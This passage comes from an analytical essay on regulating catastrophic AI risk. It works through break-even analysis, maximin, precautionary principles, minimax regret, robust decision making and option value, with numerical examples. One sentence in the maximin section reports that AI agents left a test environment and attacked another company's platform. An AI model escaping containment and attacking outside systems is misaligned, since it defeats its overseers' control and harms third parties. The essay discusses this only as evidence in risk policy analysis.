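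It can help to split r into the share of total risk that the rule covers and the reduction it achieves within that share. Suppose the rule applies to developers responsible for half of the total risk and makes their systems 40% less likely to cause a catastrophe. Then r = 0.5 × 0.4 = 20%. If most of the risk comes from developers abroad and the rule covers only a tenth of the total, r falls to 4% and the break-even probability rises to 2.5% a year. A rule could also make r negative by moving development to less careful companies, in which case no probability of catastrophe would justify it. Engineers, lawyers and trade economists may be able to estimate some of these effects separately.

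The choice of L can also decide the result. For the death of a tenth of the US population, valued at $442 trillion as in the earlier example, the same $1 billion rule would break even at about one chance in 88,000 a year. Almost anyone who takes the danger seriously would think the probability is at least that high, so nearly every $1 billion rule that removed a fifth of the risk would pass. An agency that wants to justify a rule can do so by choosing a large enough disaster. It should therefore show results for several sizes of loss and explain why the rule would be equally effective against each.

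#### Solving for effectiveness instead

An analyst who has an estimate of the probability can rearrange the formula to find how effective the rule must be: r > C ÷ (p × L). For example, the Forecasting Research Institute panel's 62% chance of a smaller AI disaster by 2050 is about 4% a year if spread evenly. If each such disaster cost $100 billion, a rule costing $1 billion a year would have to prevent about a quarter of them. The panel's question also covered events that killed as few as 50 people, which could cost far less, so the rule would probably have to prevent a larger share.

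US security officials have faced the same problem. They could estimate the cost of screening travellers or cargo but had no reliable probability for an attack. In 2008, Henry Willis and Tom LaTourrette of RAND studied a Department of Homeland Security plan to require passports or similar documents from people entering the country by land. Using a commercial risk model, they estimated expected terrorism losses at $2.7 billion to $5.2 billion a year, depending on how they valued deaths and injuries. To cover its cost, the rule would have to reduce those losses by 7% to 13%. If the true risk were half as large, the rule would have to reduce losses by 14% to 26%.

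Officials still had to use their judgement about whether document checks could prevent a tenth of terrorism losses, but they and their critics could now argue about that specific claim. Someone who thought most attackers would enter by air or already lived in the country had a clear reason to doubt the rule.

### Counting the other effects

A rule usually does more than reduce the chance of one catastrophe, so the analyst should account for its known effects before calculating the threshold. If B is the yearly value of its other benefits and D is the yearly cost of delayed innovation, the condition becomes

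p > (C + D − B) ÷ (r × L).

Suppose the safety-testing rule also prevents $400 million of ordinary fraud a year. The expected benefit of preventing a catastrophe then has to cover only the remaining $600 million of the rule's annual cost, and the break-even probability falls from 0.5% to 0.3% a year. But if the rule also delays $5.8 billion of economic gains each year, as in the earlier illustration, the break-even probability rises to 3.2%. An agency that left out these delayed gains would approve the rule at a 1% annual chance of catastrophe, even though the rule's expected costs would exceed its expected benefits.

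Analysts can also use break-even analysis to test claims about innovation. At a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe, the testing rule's expected benefit from preventing it is 0.02 × 0.2 × $1 trillion = $4 billion. Adding the $400 million of fraud prevented and subtracting the $1 billion of compliance costs leaves $3.4 billion, so the rule is worthwhile as long as delays to innovation cost less than that each year. Opponents would then have to argue that the delays cost more, which is more useful than claiming that the rule will stifle innovation.

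#### Passing the test does not make a rule the best one

Several rules can pass a break-even test for the same hazard. For example, a licensing rule might cost $3 billion a year and remove 25% of the risk, compared with 20% for the testing rule. Assessed on its own, and again ignoring other effects, the licensing rule would break even if the annual chance of the hazard were $3 billion ÷ (0.25 × $1 trillion) = 1.2%. A regulator who believes the chance is 2% might therefore adopt it.

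That would be a mistake, because the testing rule would do better. At an annual risk of 2%, testing has a net benefit of $4 billion − $1 billion = $3 billion a year, while licensing has a net benefit of $5 billion − $3 billion = $2 billion. The regulator should compare the extra cost of licensing with its extra benefit. Licensing costs $2 billion a year more than testing and removes another 5% of the risk, so it is worth the extra cost only if the annual risk exceeds $2 billion ÷ (0.05 × $1 trillion) = 4%. Below 0.5%, neither rule is worthwhile. Testing is the better choice between 0.5% and 4%, and licensing is better above 4%.

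The same comparison would have made the UK assessment more informative by showing readers what they would have to believe to prefer the stricter, EU-style regulator. The preferred option's net cost of £351 million over ten years is equivalent to about £42 million a year, so preventing that much harm each year would justify it. The EU-style regulator would have to prevent about £861 million more harm each year than the preferred option to justify its higher cost. If its only additional benefit were to remove an extra tenth of the annual chance of a £500 billion catastrophe, that chance would have to be at least 1.7%.

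### When break-even analysis settles the matter

Sunstein recommends break-even analysis when uncertainty is bounded. In one of his examples, a cybersecurity rule costs $100 million and its benefits are between $150 million and $5 billion. Nobody can say where in that range they fall, but the agency should adopt the rule because even the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. In another example, a new technology, such as a use of AI, would cause $500 million of harm and bring benefits of between $600 million and $500 billion. By the same reasoning, banning it would be a bad idea.

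These cases are easy because the known amount lies outside the range of the unknown one. The same reasoning applies to probabilities. The testing rule has a threshold of 0.5%, so a credible range of 1% to 5% a year is enough to justify it, and a range of 0.01% to 0.1% is enough to reject it. If the range runs from 0.1% to 5%, the calculation shows which part of the range matters but does not settle the decision. Research that raised the lower limit above 0.5% would then help the regulator far more than research that reduced the upper limit from 5% to 4%.

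Break-even analysis fails in Sunstein's harder cases. Suppose a technology has benefits of $900 million and possible harms that nobody can assign probabilities to, some of them exceptionally serious. The analyst can still calculate a threshold but has no evidence to compare it with. In the hardest case, both the costs and the benefits could be anything from zero to $900 billion or more. Loss of control over AI is close to this case, because its probability has no credible range and the value of what AI could achieve is also unknown.

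Gibson and Tang (2025), in *Challenges in assessing the impacts of regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, consider break-even analysis for proposals where costs and benefits are very uncertain and the harm could be close to existential. They also discuss the precautionary principle and real options analysis, which places a value on being able to change a decision later. They want to borrow from environmental regulation by developing a standard measure of regulatory risk and more rigorous qualitative reasoning. A standard measure would help with break-even analysis because regulators could compare the effectiveness of different rules on the same scale.

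Gibson and Tang think policymakers should err on the side of caution because the potential harm is so great, but monitor the results and be willing to revise or abandon a rule as evidence arrives. This recommendation does not depend on a break-even figure. It is reasonable when there is nothing to compare a break-even threshold with, but less convincing when a credible range exists, because a cautious rule that fails the test across the whole range would cost more than its protection is worth.

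## Worst-case rules and the precautionary principle

Break-even analysis gives no answer when nobody can put a credible range on the probability of a catastrophe. A regulator can still compare how badly each option could turn out. Under maximin, the simplest worst-case rule, the regulator chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which requires no probabilities.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrated maximin in 2006 with a choice between two gambles whose probabilities are unknown to the player. In one, the player either wins $100 or gets shot. In the other, the player either wins $50 or gets a slap on the wrist. Under maximin, the player takes the $50 gamble because its worst outcome is less bad. Sunstein (2024) points out in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that the $100 gamble might be better if the chance of getting shot were only one in ten million.

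### Gardiner's three conditions

Gardiner did not recommend maximin for every decision. He took three conditions from John Rawls, who had used the rule in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) to defend principles for distributing wealth and opportunity:

- Nobody can assign reliable probabilities to the outcomes.
- The people choosing care very little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
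- The options that maximin rejects have outcomes that people could hardly accept.

Rawls thought the case for maximin was strongest when all three conditions held to a high degree, and he described it as a rule of thumb for special circumstances. Gardiner added that the threat must be credible. Without this requirement, anyone could defeat the case for a precaution by imagining a catastrophe that the precaution might cause.

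Gardiner thought that climate change met the conditions because the climate is too complex for reliable probabilities, the damage could be catastrophic, and the cost of stabilising emissions, though large, seemed manageable. He made a similar case for genetically modified crops, and the political theorist Jon Elster applied maximin to nuclear power. Sunstein remarks that the crop and nuclear examples now look badly out of date. This shows how easily careful people can wrongly think a technology meets the conditions, though it does not refute the conditions themselves.

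### Does AI meet them?

Whether probabilities are missing depends on the hazard. Maximin is unsuitable for decisions about AI-assisted fraud, and using it for biological weapons would mean ignoring the results of any tests of individual steps. It is better suited to loss of control over AI, because informed groups give very different probabilities and no track record shows which group to believe.

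Human extinction and a permanent loss of control are clearly outcomes that people could hardly accept. However, the option that maximin recommends must not have an equally terrible outcome of its own, and whether this holds for AI is disputed.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. In the earlier calculation based on Jones's model, some people would accept a 24% risk of extinction in return for much faster growth. These people care more than "very little" about the gains, as does a patient with an incurable disease, for whom the guaranteed minimum is an early death.

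These examples count against a ban, but a milder precaution may give up much less. Suppose a rule requiring developers to protect their most capable models from theft costs $1 billion a year and delays nothing. Its cost would be about 0.003% of US national income, which most people would hardly miss. A safety test that delays new systems by a month is a harder case. In the earlier licensing example, a one-year delay to new medicines caused 50,000 deaths on average, so a one-month delay would cause about 4,200. The condition therefore has to be checked for each proposed rule rather than for AI as a whole.

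Credibility is also difficult to judge because a regulator who cannot estimate a probability must still decide whether it is negligible. *How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) describes the same problem in the debate about AI welfare. One version of the precautionary principle calls for protecting any AI system with a significant probability of being sentient. But researchers disagree about what counts as a sign of consciousness and how much weight each sign deserves, so they cannot say with confidence whether a given system meets that threshold.

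A regulator who cannot estimate the probability of a disaster can partly rely on evidence about how it would begin. AI agents have already left a test environment and attacked another company's platform, so at least one early step towards a loss of control has occurred. Nobody has comparable evidence for the suggestion that AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster. A regulator can reasonably treat loss of control as a credible threat and ignore the cooling scenario, although the incident does not show that people would be unable to stop a more capable system.

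### Sunstein's objections and replies

Sunstein considers four objections to using maximin under uncertainty. One is that uncertainty does not exist. He rejects this objection because a person's choices can imply a probability without giving any evidence for that probability.

Another objection is that Gardiner's argument is trivial. If people can remove a possible catastrophe for $1, they should obviously pay, and they don't need a philosophical principle to see that. The condition about gains restricts maximin to cases like this, while real disputes are about expensive precautions. Sunstein thinks this is a real problem. Defenders of maximin could drop the condition, but they would then have to explain why society should give up large gains. For AI, though, even the restricted version has some use. Narayanan and Kapoor would require a government to justify even a modest restriction to everyone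 it affects, and the government could offer Gardiner's argument when it has no probability estimate.

Economists objected to Rawls on different grounds, arguing that only someone with infinite risk aversion would follow maximin. Suppose one option gives a 99.9999% chance of great wealth and a one-in-a-million chance of a terrible outcome. The other gives a 60% chance of a very bad outcome and a 40% chance of an outcome just short of terrible. Maximin selects the second option, which seems absurd. Sunstein replies that maximin is meant for people who don't know the probabilities, and the example supplies them. He concedes the objection has some force under bounded uncertainty. If the chance of disaster is known to be between 0.02% and 0.05%, a regulator who follows maximin still acts as though the disaster were certain.

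*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) argues that risk avoidance is a better basis for the precautionary principle than ambiguity aversion. Ambiguity aversion is a dislike of unknown probabilities, while risk avoidance means giving more weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. On this view, a regulator could be especially cautious about a well-measured 1% chance of extinction, and could give the worst case extra weight without ignoring other outcomes.

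The objection Sunstein finds most persuasive is that pure uncertainty is rare, so regulators would seldom need maximin. In an earlier article, *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein wrote that the rule is generally "a terrible idea" for regulation but listed four situations in which it is attractive. In one, the worst case is very bad and fairly likely. In another, it is unlikely but so bad that its expected cost is still large. The other two involve fat-tailed distributions and Knightian uncertainty, where probabilities cannot be assigned. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports action in the first two situations, so maximin adds most when there are no probabilities to use.

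#### A rough comparison without probabilities

Sunstein proposes asking how much worse the worst case is than the alternatives, and how much society would lose by avoiding it. Suppose that allowing a technology could bring anything from a gain of $2 billion a year to a loss of $10 million, and that a ban brings neither. Maximin supports the ban, but a regulator would give up a possible $2 billion to avoid a fairly minor loss. If the possible gain were $10 million and the possible loss $2 billion, the ban would look sensible. The regulator doesn't need probabilities for this comparison, but does need to know roughly how large the gains and losses are.

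Looking at one hazard at a time can also hide a drawback of maximin. Sunstein imagines a society that faces many possible catastrophes of unknown probability, as well as many lesser harms, some of them 90% likely. If it spends everything it can on preventing one catastrophe, it may have nothing left for the others or for the harms that are 90% likely.

Sunstein concludes that maximin makes most sense when one option has a much worse worst case, the possible gains are similar, and the precaution does not cost much. No simple rule settles the hardest cases. Where catastrophe is a real possibility and waiting would be imprudent, he thinks strong protective measures are reasonable, for AI as well as for pandemics and climate change, even if some prove unnecessary. This judgement goes further than his conditions support, because the possible gains from AI are not similar with and without severe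 restrictions. He also warns regulators to consider best cases that "may promise miracles".

### Weak and strong precautionary principles

Governments and campaigners more often appeal to the precautionary principle than to maximin. It is a family of principles, with more than 20 definitions, that permit or require protective action before anyone has proved a harm. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, arranges three well-known versions by strictness:

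| Form | Source | Threats covered | Who has to prove what | Role of cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Rio Declaration, 1992 | Serious or irreversible damage | Not stated | Measures must be cost-effective |
| Strong | Wingspread Statement, 1998 | Any threat to health or the environment | Those proposing the activity carry the burden of proof | Not mentioned |
| Super-strong | Friends of the Earth testimony to the US Senate, 2002 | Significant damage to health or the environment | Science must show that the damage will not occur | Not mentioned |

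Under the weak form, a government could require safety tests for advanced AI systems without first proving that they could cause a catastrophe. Under the super-strong form, it would keep every such system off the market until somebody proved it harmless, which no developer of a general-purpose model could do. Kaivanto notes that this standard is stricter than proof beyond reasonable doubt in a criminal trial.

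Sunstein argued in *The Paralyzing Principle* that the strong form of the precautionary principle, applied consistently, forbids every option, including doing nothing. For example, it forbids a hospital from using a diagnostic AI system that might make dangerous mistakes. But it also forbids refusing the system, because doctors without it may miss diseases that it would have found. A regulator can apply the strong form only by ignoring one of these dangers. The weak form avoids this problem because it does not require action against every threat.

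*There is no core to precaution* (2009), a reply to Gardiner, rejects a scale of precaution from weak to strong. It describes precaution as a collection of practices with no common measure of strictness, like those sailors use in navigation. That may be true of precaution in everyday life, but in law the differences in the table still matter, because the burden of proof determines who loses when the evidence is inconclusive.

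#### Permission or duty?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that the precautionary principle and the right to life already oblige states under international law to reduce the risk of human extinction from AI. In their view, concern among AI experts is enough to show a threat of serious or irreversible damage, and scientific disagreement does not excuse inaction.

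The rulings that Druzin and colleagues cite more clearly support allowing states to take precautions than requiring them to. The World Trade Organization's appeal body has held that governments may rely in good faith on a respected minority view in science, and EU courts have allowed restrictions when studies were inconclusive. To support a duty, Druzin and colleagues cite a case about seabed mining, in which an international maritime tribunal found that states must take care where there are plausible indications of risk. They acknowledge that the precautionary principle's exact legal meaning remains unclear. They also want AI developers to carry the burden of proof, because developers know most about their own products, but they accept that this reading lacks sufficient international support. In 2010 the International Court of Justice held that a precautionary approach did not reverse the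 burden of proof under the treaty before it.

People also disagree about the word "cost-effective" in the Rio Declaration. Suppose a government can halve a risk with a $1 billion rule or a $3 billion rule. On Druzin and colleagues' reading, the cheaper rule is cost-effective even if halving the risk is worth only $500 million. They stress that the word does not mean cost-benefit analysis. Kaivanto takes it to mean that a precaution must bring more benefits than costs, in which case the government should adopt neither rule. The weak principle can justify a precaution that fails a cost-benefit test only on the first reading.

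### Wrong bans and wrong approvals

Industry groups in Europe have promoted an "innovation principle" since 2013, under which governments should fully assess how a proposed rule would affect innovation. Like the precautionary principle, it has weak and strong forms. The American think tank ITIF argued for a strong form in 2019, saying that speculative concerns about AI should not hold back its concrete benefits.

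Kaivanto argues that the weak forms of the two principles are compatible, because each requires the regulator to count the losses from banning something harmless as well as those from approving something harmful. The argument uses signal detection theory, a method for making decisions from imperfect evidence.

In the model, the regulator sees a test result x that tends to be higher for harmful technologies. Results for harmless technologies follow a bell curve centred on zero. Results for harmful ones follow an equally wide curve centred on d′, measured in standard deviations, so a larger d′ means that the test separates the two groups better. The regulator bans the technology if x is above a threshold x*. The threshold with the lowest expected cost is

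x* = d′ ÷ 2 + ln(K) ÷ d′,

where

K = (chance it is harmless × cost of a wrong ban) ÷ (chance it is harmful × cost of a wrong approval).

Suppose a technology has a 2% chance of being harmful, a wrong approval would cost $10 trillion and a wrong ban would cost $1 trillion. Then K = (0.98 × 1) ÷ (0.02 × 10) = 4.9. If d′ is 1, the threshold is 0.5 + 1.6 = 2.1, which only about 2% of harmless technologies would exceed. About 14% of harmful ones would exceed it, so the regulator would approve the other 86%. This threshold still has the lowest expected cost, because harmful technologies are rare and wrong bans are expensive. If a wrong approval would instead cost $442 trillion, K would fall to 0.11 and the threshold to −1.7, and the regulator would ban about 96% of harmless technologies.

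When the threshold is extremely low, almost any test result would lead to a ban, so the regulator has little reason to wait for the test. Kaivanto calls this a red light and identifies it with weak precaution. When the threshold is extremely high, the regulator can approve at once. This is a green light, and it matches the weak innovation principle. Both principles come from the same formula, applied to different costs. Between the two extremes is an amber zone, where the regulator should wait and monitor.

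The amber zone is wider when the evidence is better. Suppose a regulator acts without waiting when there is less than a 1% chance that a test would rightly reverse the decision. For the regulator to act immediately, the expected cost of one mistake must be about 775 times that of the other with d′ = 2, about 17 times with d′ = 1, and about 3.6 times with d′ = 0.5. In the example where K is 4.9, a regulator with the weakest of these tests would approve the technology immediately, while one with a better test would wait for the result. If the test provides no information, the regulator acts on any difference in expected costs, however small. Kaivanto uses this to explain polarisation. People who do not trust the science rely only on their own view of the costs, so some demand a ban and others want no restrictions.

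Each strong principle treats one of the mistakes as infinitely bad. K is then zero or infinite, so no evidence can change the decision, and the two principles really conflict.

This is a convincing account of how the weak forms fit together, but it requires a probability that the technology is harmful, so it cannot replace maximin where no probability exists. Kaivanto also accepts that interest groups would dispute the inputs, and that nobody can list the costs of mistakes for a general-purpose AI model because its possible uses are open-ended. The approach therefore suits a medical device that uses AI much better than it suits the general-purpose model inside it.

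### The case for precaution on AI

Tokson applies maximin to AI. Under his precautionary rule, policymakers should choose the approach with the least bad worst case when an uncertain technology could cause a catastrophe, so he favours regulating AI now. He described California's SB 1047 as a small step in the right direction. The bill would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most capable models, but the governor vetoed it in September 2024. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Arbel, Tokson and Lin, 2024), a longer article, considers how the law should deal with AI as a technology and not only with its particular uses.

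Maximin is a poor fit for the kind of rule that Tokson supports. Suppose the chance of extinction is 5% without safety requirements and 1% with them. The worst outcome is extinction either way, so maximin gives no reason to prefer the requirements, even though they remove four-fifths of the risk. The same is true of any safety rule that makes a catastrophe less likely but still possible. A regulator who values the reduction is using at least rough probabilities, and is again relying on something like expected value.

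A stricter rule could also have terrible outcomes. If careful companies have to stop, less careful developers elsewhere may take the lead and cause the catastrophe the rule was meant to prevent. A long delay could also leave the world without medicines or defences needed in a severe pandemic. Under maximin, these outcomes belong in the comparison as worst cases of restriction, although critics of precaution usually describe them as forgone benefits. If both options could end in extinction, maximin does not favour either one.

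Tokson concedes that regulation might be unjustified if the uncertain benefits it blocks probably outweigh AI's uncertain harms. This is sensible, but anyone who concedes it is no longer considering only worst cases. In a passage that Druzin and colleagues quote, the legal scholar John McGinnis makes the opposite mistake by contrasting the "certainty of substantial benefits" from AI with the lack of consensus about existential risk. Some benefits are certain, but the very large ones that would justify accepting a catastrophic risk are also forecasts.

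In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty*, Howell (2024) objects to precautionary rules on different grounds, arguing that rules based on risk management cannot prevent harms that nobody can know in advance. Howell prefers insurance and other ways of remedying harm afterwards. This could work well for a faulty product or a failed business system, but it offers no protection against extinction or a permanent loss of control, because nobody could collect compensation afterwards.

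### Weighing the best case against the worst

Decision theorists agree that nobody should choose an option if another is at least as good in every possible case and better in some. Dominitz and Manski (2025) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that there is no single best way to choose beyond that. Several rules avoid maximin's exclusive focus on the worst outcome.

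Farber favours a weighted average of the best and worst cases. If α is the weight on the worst case, an option scores

(1 − α) × best case + α × worst case.

With α = 1 this rule is maximin, and with α = 0 the regulator looks only at the best case. Suppose a new AI technology could bring a gain of $2 trillion or a loss of $900 billion, while a ban is worth zero. In trillions of dollars, allowing it scores 2 × (1 − α) − 0.9 × α = 2 − 2.9α. The regulator allows the technology if this score is above zero, which is true when α is below 2 ÷ 2.9 ≈ 0.69. If the worst case is a loss of $10 trillion, the score is 2 − 12α and the limit drops to about 0.17.

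| Best case | Worst case | Allow if the weight on the worst case is below |
|---|---|---|
| $2 trillion | −$900 billion | 0.69 |
| $2 trillion | −$10 trillion | 0.17 |
| $2 trillion | −$442 trillion | 0.005 |
| $20 trillion | −$10 trillion | 0.67 |

A regulator with a weight of 0.4 would allow the technology in the first row and ban it in the second. Two regulators who agree on every row could also reach opposite decisions if one is more pessimistic. The dispute is then about the weight and which extreme outcomes are plausible enough to include, and the formula determines neither. Either side can try to change the result by proposing a more extreme outcome, such as a worse disaster or a better cure.

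Farber considers it an advantage that these choices are visible. Officials have to decide what the best and worst outcomes worth considering are, and how pessimistic to be. Politicians and the public can understand all three choices, and a central office could check whether agencies make them consistently. An agency that used a weight of 0.2 for one technology and 0.8 for another would have to explain why.

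The weight looks much like a probability, and with only two outcomes the calculation is identical to an expected value in which the worst case has probability α. Someone who says the probability is unknown but sets the weight at 0.4 therefore has to defend that number as an attitude to uncertainty, not a forecast. The rule also ignores everything between the extremes, so two technologies with the same best and worst cases get the same score even if one usually brings large benefits and the other usually brings none. Farber describes a version that adds the expected value of the better-understood outcomes in the middle, but it requires probabilities for those outcomes.

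### Minimax regret

A regulator can also ask how much each option might fall short of the best choice in hindsight. This shortfall is the regret, and under minimax regret the regulator chooses the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. In the following example, a licensing rule keeps most of the possible gains from AI and prevents most of the possible losses. The figures are in trillions of dollars:

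| Option | Value if AI goes well | Value if AI goes badly | Regret if well | Regret if badly | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | 2.0 | −0.9 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| License | 1.6 | −0.3 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Ban | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |

Licensing has the smallest maximum regret. Under maximin, the regulator would choose the ban, since its worst outcome, zero, is the best of the three worst outcomes. Under the weighted rule, the regulator would allow the technology if the weight on the worst case were below 0.4, license it if the weight were between 0.4 and 0.84, and ban it if the weight were above 0.84.

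Economists have used minimax regret to study climate policy when they cannot assign probabilities to how sensitive the climate is or how much damage warming would do. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate-economy models, finds that maximin is often too conservative for such problems. Minimax regret counts missed gains as well as losses and does not require a weight, but it still depends on the worst case. If the only options are to allow AI or ban it, the rule favors a ban whenever the worst loss exceeds the best gain.

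The result can also change when someone adds an option that is not itself chosen. Suppose the regulator can only allow or ban the technology. The largest regret is $0.9 trillion for allowing it and $2 trillion for banning it, so the regulator allows it. Now add an emergency defence programme that would lose $1 trillion if AI goes well and gain $1.5 trillion if it goes badly. The programme is the best choice if AI goes badly, so the regret in that case rises to $2.4 trillion for allowing the technology and $1.5 trillion for the ban. The largest regrets are now $2.4 trillion for allowing, $2 trillion for the ban and $3 trillion for the programme, so the regulator switches to the ban. Whoever draws up the list of options can therefore influence the decision without changing any facts about AI.

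#### Outcomes that nobody has listed

All these rules need a list of possible outcomes. Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, extend minimax regret by adding a "none of the above" outcome. The decision-maker gives each outcome a number from zero to one for how fully they count it as possible. These numbers are not probabilities and need not add up to one. The decision-maker then multiplies each regret by the number for that outcome. Nobody knows what the extra outcome would be worth, so the decision-maker sets limits on how much better or worse each option could be if it happened.

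Suppose the regulator again chooses between allowing and banning the technology, and counts the listed outcomes fully. In an unlisted outcome, the ban would be better by up to $10 trillion and never worse. If the regulator gives the unlisted outcome a weight of 0.3, the largest regret from allowing the technology is 0.3 × $10 trillion = $3 trillion, which is more than the $2 trillion from the ban, so the regulator should choose the ban. With a weight of 0.1, the regulator should still allow the technology.

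This is a precise version of one argument for precaution, that a familiar option is safer because surprises tend to be bad. The argument fails if surprises could be as good as they are bad. If an unlisted outcome could also make the technology better than the ban by up to $10 trillion, the ban's largest regret also rises to $3 trillion and it loses its advantage. People have repeatedly found both new uses and new dangers in AI systems, so to rely on this argument, a regulator would need evidence that the bad surprises will be larger.

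Dominitz and Manski found that maximin does not work well with these weights. If every outcome has a positive value, an outcome that the decision-maker considers impossible gets a weight of zero, so its weighted value is also zero. That makes it the worst case for every option, and all the options tie.

### Robust decision making

Researchers at RAND developed robust decision making for problems where analysts disagree too much to settle on one forecast. They use a computer to test each policy against hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions, then look for the conditions in which it fails. They redesign the policy to deal with those failures and run the tests again. Farber compares the process to stress-testing, except that it includes favourable futures as well as bad ones.

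In a simplified example, a safety-testing rule costs $1 billion a year and protects against a $1 trillion disaster. Analysts disagree about whether the yearly chance of the disaster is 0.1%, 1% or 5%, whether the rule removes 5%, 20% or 50% of that chance, and whether delays to innovation cost nothing or $3 billion a year. These assumptions can combine in 3 × 3 × 2 = 18 ways.

The rule's benefits exceed its costs in eight of the 18 futures. It fails in all six where the chance of disaster is 0.1%, and redesigning it probably wouldn't change that. In two others, it fails only because of the delays. For example, if the chance is 1% and the rule removes 20% of it, the $2 billion benefit covers the cost of testing but not the added cost of the delays. The analysts therefore add a fast track for low-risk products, which cuts the cost of delay to at most $500 million without weakening the protection.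 The rule now succeeds in ten futures. It still fails where the chance of disaster is 0.1%, and where the chance is 1% and the rule removes only 5% of it.

The rule succeeds in ten of the 18 futures, but this does not give it a 56% chance of being worthwhile, because the analysts chose which combinations to include. Adding more futures with a low chance of disaster would reduce the share without any new evidence. Running 100,000 cases on a computer has the same limitation, and it cannot include a danger that nobody has put into the model. Robust decision making is more useful for improving a rule than for deciding between a rule and a ban. In this example, the regulator has found a cheaper design that works at least as well in every future, without having to decide which forecast is right.

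## Waiting, testing and reversible decisions

A regulator can often wait for more information before approving an AI system, or approve it and withdraw it later. Worst-case rules leave out these possibilities because they treat a decision about AI as if it were made only once. Option value is the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, and it can reverse the result of an ordinary expected-value calculation.

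### A decision in two periods

Suppose an AI system would bring benefits of $10 billion in each of two periods. There is a 20% chance that the system is harmful, in which case using it in the second period would cause a loss of $80 billion. If a regulator approves it now and can never withdraw it, the expected value is $4 billion (10 + 10 − 0.2 × 80).

If the regulator waits and learns nothing, the odds stay the same in the second period. Release would then be worth 10 − 16 = −6, so the regulator would never approve the system, and waiting would be worth zero. On these figures, the regulator should approve the system immediately.

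The answer changes if researchers can find out for free, before the second period, whether the system is harmful. Waiting still gives up the first period's benefits, but the regulator now releases the system only if it is safe, and there is an 80% chance that it is. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, twice as much as irreversible release. Releasing the system at once and withdrawing it if it proves harmful would be better still, with a value of 10 + 8 = 18.

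Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, described this effect for irreversible building on wild land. Economists call their correction quasi-option value, the amount by which the chance to learn raises the value of waiting, here 8 − 0 = 8. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, compare it to a tax on the irreversible choice. An analyst who ignored learning would value release at 4 and waiting at zero, and wrongly choose release. Subtracting the tax of 8 lowers the value of release to −4, so waiting is the better choice.

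This correction is never negative, but waiting is not always best. If the system brought 15 in the first period instead of 10, irreversible release would be worth 9 and waiting would still be worth 8. Waiting is also worth less if the research misses some harmful systems. If it detects only a share q of them, waiting is worth 8 − 14 × (1 − q), because the system has a 20% chance of being harmful and each missed harmful system causes a net loss of 70. With the original first-period benefit of 10, waiting beats irreversible release only if the research would catch more than about 71% of harmful systems.

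The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists three conditions for quasi-option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. It adds that a policy's costs can also be irreversible, for example when companies have to buy equipment that has only one use. Business economists have a related concept, the real option, which is a company's right, but not obligation, to invest later. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how the two concepts are connected.

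### Does anyone learn without using the system?

The example assumed that researchers could discover the harm while the system stayed off the market. Fisher and Hanemann call this independent learning, and contrast it with dependent learning, where the information comes only from going ahead. An oil company has to drill before it knows how much oil lies off the California coast, but biologists can study the medicinal plants in a forest without cutting it down. The table applies the distinction to the AI system:

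| How the regulator learns | Can the system be withdrawn? | Release now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| From research, while waiting | No | 4 | 8 |
| From research, while waiting | Yes | 18 | 8 |
| Only from use | No | 4 | 0 |
| Only from use | Yes | 18 | 0 |

Waiting is better only when research can reveal the harm and release is irreversible. Economists disagree about how fast society should adopt AI largely because they make different assumptions about these two conditions.

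### Learning that comes with time

Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model a technology that raises economic growth but may turn out to be harmful. Each industry can adopt it or keep its old technology. If a disaster occurs, some of the industries that adopted it cannot switch back, and a more capable technology does more damage. Society learns about the risk as time passes, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming, however few industries use the technology.

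An industry should adopt the technology once its gain from doing so exceeds

μ × λ × η × (loss if a disaster strikes and it cannot switch back),

where μ is the current probability that the technology is the harmful kind, λ is the yearly rate at which the disaster would then arrive, and η is the chance that the industry is stuck. Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example starts with 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.5, or 0.5% a year. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls from 20% to about 8%, and after 40 years to about 3%.

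The best adoption path is slow at first and then accelerates. If the technology raises growth from 2% to 2.6% a year, the formula implies that about 3% of industries should have adopted it after 20 years and 29% after 30, with full adoption after about 40. If it raises growth to 3.8% instead, full adoption takes almost 60 years. A more productive technology should therefore spread more slowly, because its potential damage also grows faster and because a delay matters less when most of the benefits lie far in the future. The result reverses for industries where the damage would be smaller than what the technology produces.

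These figures are not a timetable for AI. The 20% is double the roughly 10% median for existential risk in a survey of AI experts, to allow for lesser harms, and answers to such surveys depend heavily on the wording. The example also assumes that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so almost nothing is lost by waiting in the early years. This assumption does not fit AI systems that already save people hours of work. Acemoglu and Lensman say that their conclusions depend on their assumptions, and that faster adoption could be best if regulation can prevent misuse.

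Acemoglu and Lensman argue more convincingly that companies may move too fast. A company that bears only part of the damage will adopt the technology sooner than is best for society. A government could correct this with a different tax for each industry, or keep the technology out of the most dangerous industries until the risk has fallen far enough. They call the second policy a regulatory sandbox, although the term usually means a supervised trial with a limited number of users.

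### Learning that comes from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption "lab learning" and replaces it with learning by doing. In the Gans model, the chance of discovering that a system is harmful equals the share of the economy that uses it. People therefore learn nothing about a system that nobody uses, but find out within one period whether it is harmful if everybody uses it. A harmful system does damage in every period that people use it.

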